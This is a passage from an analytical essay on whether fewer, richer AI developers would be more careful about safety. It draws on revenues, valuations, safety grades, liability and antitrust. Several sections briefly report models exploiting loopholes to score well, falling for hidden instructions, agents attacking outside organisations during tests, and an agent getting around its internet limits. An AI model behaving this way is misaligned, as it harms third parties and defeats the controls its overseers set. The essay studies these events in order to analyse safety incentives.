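| Google (Alphabet) | $403 billion (2025, audited) | $129 billion | About $3.8 trillion (end of 2025) | Search advertising |
| Meta | $201 billion (2025, audited) | $83 billion | About $1.7 trillion (end of 2025) | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram |
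| xAI | $0.1 billion (Q3 2025, unaudited) | −$1.5 billion (net loss) | $250 billion (February 2026) | SpaceX's rockets and satellite internet |

Despite their losses, OpenAI and Anthropic have enough money for now that a larger safety team would not endanger either company. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That would cover about three years of operating losses at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised about $105 billion more when it listed on the stock market in November.

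However, both have promised to spend far more than they have. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized sales of $50 billion at the end of November. Anthropic's commitments come to some $900 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Both companies need to keep growing very fast to pay for this, which gives them a reason to hurry that a bank with a local monopoly did not have.

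Even Meta needs outside money. It was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of how capable AI models are. In its 2026 data, the median time a model stayed at the top was about seven weeks. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Once an open model is good enough for a task, many companies can offer it and compete on price.

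A developer can lose its lead and still keep its customers, especially if they have built their own software around its models. More than half of the 500 largest American companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. But OpenAI's recent sales suggest that many customers care who has the better model. Its revenue surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. Revenue then stayed flat for two months, largely because GPT-6.2 was a disappointment, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal.

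Prices are also falling. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. It told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

Competition of this kind greatly reduces franchise value. In the basic example, a margin of 10 gave a firm future rents worth 90, because the firm expected to keep them indefinitely. If a rival has a 20 percent chance in each period of taking those rents for good, they are worth about 26. The expected loss from the shortcut then falls from 4.5 to 1.3, which is less than the gain of 3, so the firm takes the shortcut. It would refuse only if the rival's chance of taking the rents was below about 5 percent per period.

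### What Anthropic's shareholders are paying for

Investors nevertheless value the leading developers highly. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Its total assets were $147 billion in June, or roughly $250 billion counting the money it raised in November. By the measure economists use for banks, the difference of about $1 trillion would count as franchise value.

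For a bank, that measure mostly reflects rents it already earns. Anthropic still makes an operating loss, so its shareholders are paying mainly for rents they hope it will earn later. Part of that $1 trillion therefore depends on business Anthropic has yet to win, and the chance to win it can make a developer hurry. Nobody can say how large that part is, because the share price combines the value of keeping current customers with the value of winning new ones.

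The estimates also change quickly. Prospective investors thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion in early October and as little as $1.1 trillion a month later, after they had seen its accounts and technology shares had fallen. By December, Anthropic's shares had climbed to 45 percent above their original price of $83. Because the company's value can change by hundreds of billions of dollars without an accident, it is hard for managers to know how much a disaster would cost.

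The people who run Anthropic have a personal stake in its survival. Its seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, a holding worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, which would leave them with about $30 billion. A disaster would cost them much more than the MAX crashes cost Boeing's managers.

### Grading the developers' safety

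The best-known comparison of how carefully developers behave is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For the edition of July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will manage dangerous capabilities
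- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity
- governance and accountability
- information sharing.

Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
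|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering also helps a company's grade directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives the experts evidence they would otherwise lack. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

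The grades are based largely on public policies, research and company disclosures (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A company that writes good documents can therefore get a higher grade than an equally careful one that publishes less. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

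Mistral, a French developer of open models, objected that the framework did not suit its way of working, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some methods that developers of closed models use, such as cutting off users who misuse a model, don't work once anyone can download the model.

### Do richer developers score better?

Among the five developers in the first table, those with richer parent companies scored worse. Google, Meta and xAI averaged 1.33, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no other business, averaged 2.47. This is very weak evidence, because if the scores had nothing to do with money, the two independent companies would still take the top two places one time in ten.

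Comparing each company with itself over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, but its grade was the same in July as in December. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in the year to September, and its grade fell from C+ to C. xAI acquired a much richer parent in February and dropped from D to F. These cases don't suggest that money soon makes a developer more careful. But seven months is a short time, and the institute added two indicators between the editions, so the grades are not perfectly comparable.

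The bottom of the ranking fits somewhat better with the idea that financial slack makes firms safer. DeepSeek and Mistral, which are much smaller than the American leaders, both received failing scores. But Alibaba, which makes large profits from online shopping, scored slightly below Z.ai, a far smaller Chinese company. Nationality, open models and less capable technology could also explain the low scores.

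Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, but its score was half of Anthropic's. The experts advised it to set up a way of auditing its safety framework and to protect whistleblowers better. Meta could easily pay for both, and for anything else they recommended, so spare money alone evidently doesn't lead a company to take these steps.

The same comparison is weaker evidence about franchise value. Meta's rents come from Facebook and Instagram, and few people would leave Instagram because Meta's safety framework lacked an audit. Meta's AI could endanger those rents only by causing a disaster serious enough to turn governments or advertisers against the whole company. Anthropic has fewer rents, but an AI disaster could eliminate all of them.

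Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with a stated focus on safety, and it has recruited people who share that interest. It was cautious before it had much revenue. Its high grade may therefore reflect who works there more than what it stands to lose.

A second set of measurements covers how the models behave rather than what companies publish. In late 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker that covers 17 tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one test measured how often a model exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. Another measured how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it read.

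| Developer | Model | Exploited loopholes | Model | Fell for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | — | — |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | — | Slightly more often than Google's |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | — | — |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |

On the first test, the two developers without outside profits again did best. Google had one of the worst results on that test and the best on the other, though the tests used different Google models, one of them Flash, a cheaper model. So Google's wealth does not consistently predict its results. There is reason for some caution about the comparison because Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, although Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently.

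### What developers held back in 2026

The grades leave out decisions to stop training a model or not to release one, which are the most costly a developer can make. Several developers made such decisions in 2026, mostly after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

| When | Developer | What it held back | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos, its most capable model | The model's ability to find security flaws in software |
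| June and July | Anthropic, OpenAI | Wider access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Intervention by the US government |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for new products, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its AI agents had attacked another company during a test |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly set-up tests |
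| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and some uses of its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on its internet access |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits |

The June and July restrictions were not voluntary. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government asked it to. The government had already made Anthropic restrict its new models for about two and a half weeks in June.

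*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. Both companies had been testing how well their models could hack when the models reached real organisations outside the test. News reports disagree about what led to OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around its internet limits on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

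Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a version of Muse over safety and security concerns, but he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

These delays were short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, according to *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter by the commentator Zvi. The company had skipped one version of its best model and lost perhaps six weeks.

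### Why they stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic had little evidence that they would lose customers. Both companies' revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, when the public learned of the attacks. OpenAI's sales stalled later, but insiders blamed a weak model. Customers may have stayed partly because the companies had paused, so this doesn't prove that security failures have no effect on sales. Still, airlines similarly lost few passengers after a crash. The main victims of the attacks were also outsiders, who could not punish the developers by taking their business elsewhere.

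Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed for a listing, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Anthropic filed the same month. American law lets investors sue a company that hides serious risks before a listing, so both had a reason to disclose what had happened and show they were dealing with it.

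Going public also gives a company a reason to avoid delays, because investors pay for growth. Investors do not seem to have minded the risks much once they knew about them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). It also warned of liabilities that its insurance might not cover, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). The company still raised $81.3 billion, one of the largest sums ever in an initial public offering.

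Regulators clearly caused what happened in June and July. They may also have influenced the later pauses, because the government had just shown that it could stop a release within days. By September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several developers, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. But President Trump had publicly rejected new restrictions on AI, so neither company had much reason to expect a tough new law.

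The companies would probably give their mission as the reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down in an essay published on 12 September. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports that he followed the essay with a second one on legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. But a sense of mission had not been enough to hold Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to their earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, all four had weakened or dropped those promises.

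A simpler explanation for the August and September pauses is that the companies had lost control of some of their systems and needed time to fix the safeguards, and stopping for a few weeks cost little. Two weeks of operating losses at OpenAI's third-quarter rate come to about $1.7 billion, or 0.14 percent of its valuation. A pause that reduced the chance of losing the whole company by 0.14 percentage points would have been worth that much to shareholders.

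OpenAI's greater risk in pausing was losing ground to its rivals, since two weeks is more than a quarter of the time a model typically stays in the lead. But Anthropic was also holding back some of its training at around the same time. Shareholders' interests and concern for public safety therefore both favored pausing, and we can't tell from the pauses which mattered more.

Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos model in April is more informative, because the company gave up sales before any known accident. But a release that led to a wave of hacking could have brought lawsuits and a government ban, so a purely selfish company might have done the same. We could distinguish concern for safety from self-interest only if a developer stopped for months while its rivals carried on, at a clear cost to its shareholders. None of the five developers did that in 2025 or 2026.

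OpenAI may soon face a harder choice. In December it was nearly 20 percent behind its own revenue forecast, had put off its listing until 2027, and was preparing to sell new cybersecurity models.

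## Would fewer, richer AI developers be more careful?

A developer with a secure monopoly would be under less commercial pressure than OpenAI. The argument for letting a few developers dominate AI has four steps:

- With fewer rivals, a developer would earn rents that last.
- A disaster would cost it those rents.
- A developer well ahead of its rivals could spend some of its lead on safety and still finish first.
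- It would therefore be more careful than a developer in a crowded market.

In the race models, risk generally rose with the number of developers, which supports the conclusion. But those models rest on assumptions about how developers behave, so each step of the argument is worth checking.

### Spending a lead on safety

A lead over rivals gives a developer slack in the form of time instead of money. If one developer could finish a powerful new system in 12 months and its nearest rival in 20, the leader could spend almost eight months on extra testing and still finish first. If the rival needed only 13 months, the leader would have less than one month for that testing.

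A developer with a lead may not use it this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose technology is slightly ahead of safety research may pause and let its rival catch up if the danger is high enough. A leader whose technology is far ahead of safety research keeps racing because it would lose too much growth by waiting, even though this may be when a pause is most needed.

In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. A model typically stays in the lead for seven weeks, so the delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. But Amodei announced it while he was campaigning for new laws, and it made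 his case more convincing.

### Two promises that depend on rivals

The best evidence for the argument may be what developers have promised. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Keeping this promise would reduce the number of competitors when a race was most dangerous.

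OpenAI kept the Charter's clause on stepping aside when it restructured in 2025, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026. But the principles it published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026).

OpenAI had little to lose by keeping the promise in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit. By November 2026 it was worth $1.25 trillion, and its investors presumably did not expect it to abandon its main business to help a competitor. A valuable franchise can therefore make a company less willing to leave a race, even if it makes the company more careful in other ways.

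Anthropic used to promise that it would make its models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It gave the same reasoning in the version it adopted in July.

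Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The research centre GovAI mentions another justification for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could force Anthropic to pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it, much as DuPont had a reason not to study C8.

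Both promises suggest that developers expect to be more careful when they have fewer close rivals. But Anthropic also made commitments that apply when it is confident other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. It might therefore pause either because it is far ahead or because its rivals have agreed to pause too, and such an agreement would not require a monopoly.

### Would the rents last?

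Removing American competitors would not give a developer lasting rents if customers could switch to foreign or open models. Leads in AI have been short, and the best open models were about four months behind the leaders. A government could restrict these alternatives, but customers might get around the limits, as savers got around the ceilings on deposit rates.

Even a monopolist could face pressure to hurry. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. If he is right, the leading American developers could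 slow down without losing their lead to China, but their government might still push them to go faster.

### Harm greater than the company's value

A disaster could do far more harm than any developer could pay for. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell studied this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company must pay for any harm it causes but can't afford all of it, it will spend too little on prevention, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth.

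Suppose an AI disaster would do $20 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $10 billion would lower its probability from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The table shows who would find the precaution worthwhile, based on the companies' November 2026 valuations.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Average loss avoided | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 billion | No |
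| Shareholders of a merged OpenAI and Anthropic | $2.55 trillion | $2.55 billion | No |
| Everyone | $20 trillion | $20 billion | Yes |

A merger would help a little, because the combined company would pay for a $2 billion precaution that Anthropic alone would refuse. A monopoly might also be worth more than the two companies are now, since it could charge higher prices. But it would have to be worth $10 trillion to pay for the precaution in the example, more than two and a half times what Alphabet was worth at the end of 2025.

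These figures include only money. The people who run a developer would also want to avoid killing others or dying themselves, but that is true whether the company is rich or poor.

### Would the government rescue a sole developer?

A sole developer could also be less careful if it thought the government might rescue it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this problem "charity hazard".

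In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance the company's data centres. After an outcry, she said that she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

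David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and added, "If one fails, others will take its place." His argument is a good reason to expect no bailout in a market with five developers, but it would not apply in a market with only one.

The dispute was about financing, not accidents. But if hospitals and the military depended on one company's models, shutting that company down might be as hard for the government as replacing PG&E was for California.

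### Errors that customers notice

Competition may make companies more careful about everyday errors, because customers can see these errors and go elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides an AI system to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use the system in chatbots that sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

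In the model, these errors cost the agencies money, and more safety training makes the errors rarer. All the agencies benefit when the provider does this training, but an agency that does its own is the only one to benefit.

Tsoy found that the agencies generally invest more in safety than they would if they worked together to maximise the industry's profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from the others. If there are five agencies, their services are moderately similar, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of errors, Tsoy's formulas give about 50 percent more safety training than the agencies would choose together.

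However, adding competitors can also reduce safety, because each agency then has fewer customers and gains less from preventing errors. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety training behind each chatbot by about 17 percent, as long as the agencies do some of the training themselves. If there are enough agencies, the provider may take over the training because its work benefits so many customers, and safety can improve again.

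The provider may invest too little because it profits from greater safety only through its fees, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. For instance, if the provider negotiates a flat fee that gives it half of the benefit, it may do only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position when they sell their AI models to other businesses. The results therefore support the case for competition among these companies' customers more than among frontier developers. The main model has only one provider, so it can't be used to predict the effect of adding a second, and it leaves out catastrophes.

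### Do safety rules protect rents?

Some critics think developers talk about danger mainly to protect their profits. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would shield them from start-ups and open models. He later said Biden administration officials had told him AI would be a matter of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026). This is Andreessen's own account, and his firm invests in start-ups that such a policy would hurt.

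Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings by Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, and the writer Cory Doctorow. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the same objection to Amodei's proposals, arguing that only large companies could afford to comply. This is a problem when a rule costs every company the same amount. A safety test costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million.

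In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were sincere. But the effects of a rule matter more than its supporters' motives, because sincere people can benefit from a rule and self-interested people can be right about a danger.

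Rules can also be designed to fall mainly on the largest developers. According to Hot Air, Amodei's plan would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, a power that would threaten Anthropic's own rents. Anthropic also recommends in its safety policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary costs.

Using rents to make developers careful means protecting incumbents' rents, so supporters of the idea can't simply dismiss the critics. Customers would pay higher prices in exchange for safety that a monopolist might not provide. Concentration would also give a few companies a great deal of power. Altman, who supported slowing down, warned that too much power could accumulate in a single company, person or country, according to Asianet Newsable.

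### Liability and insurance

Legal liability could make developers more careful without protecting them from competition. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that a company unable to pay for all the harm may still take proper care under a negligence rule, because it then owes nothing.

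Suppose the law requires the $10 billion precaution from the earlier example, and Anthropic would lose its entire value only if a court held it liable.

| Rule | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $13 billion | $21.7 billion | Skips it |
| Negligence | $13 billion | $10 billion | Takes it |

Under a negligence rule, a company needs to be worth only $1 trillion to choose the precaution, instead of $10 trillion. A valuable franchise still helps, since a company worth $500 billion would skip the precaution. But courts would have to decide what proper care means for a new technology, and a disaster might ruin even a company that had done everything required of it.

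Insurance could cover some of the harm that a developer can't pay for. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. He would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, preferably a customer-owned mutual. This insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it owned alone, because the risk would then stay with the developer.

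Insurance also creates moral hazard, and Trout argues that it reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices outweigh this effect. Flat-rate deposit insurance did not meet this condition.

The amount of insurance needed is another problem. In the $20 trillion example, Anthropic would need about $8.7 trillion of cover for the savings on premiums and the reduction in its own risk to justify the $10 billion precaution. No private insurer could pay a claim that large. Insurance is therefore more promising for disasters that cost billions than for ones that cost trillions, although inspections could help prevent both.

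### Agreements between competitors

In September 2026 Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to produce less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could stop developers from working together on safety.

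Developers could cooperate by testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and pooling computing power for safety research. They could also agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. A joint pause carries more legal risk than testing because it restricts output. Felstead suggests official guidance or safe harbours, which protect companies from prosecution if they meet certain conditions.

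Developers disagree about how much antitrust law hinders them. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei asked for antitrust waivers in September 2026, while Altman said developers could start work on shared safety standards without waiting for an exemption.

An agreement about speed would let companies keep competing on price and quality. But they might also use their meetings to fix prices or divide up customers, so any exemption would need to exclude this.

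The agreement would also have to deter cheating. Suppose that each year a developer spends racing raises its own profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as a racing developer, and that getting ahead of safety research adds a 7 percent chance of disaster each year. If the developers discount future profits at 30 percent a year, the formula in Fudenberg and Koh implies that they will keep to a safe pace only if each can detect cheating within about two years. If the added chance of disaster were 6 percent a year, they would have to detect it within about ten months.

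Independent evaluators working inside each company could reveal cheating sooner. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September, and OpenAI agreed to accept them. But it would matter who paid them. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture would have a large contract to protect, much as Boeing's authorised representatives had jobs to protect.
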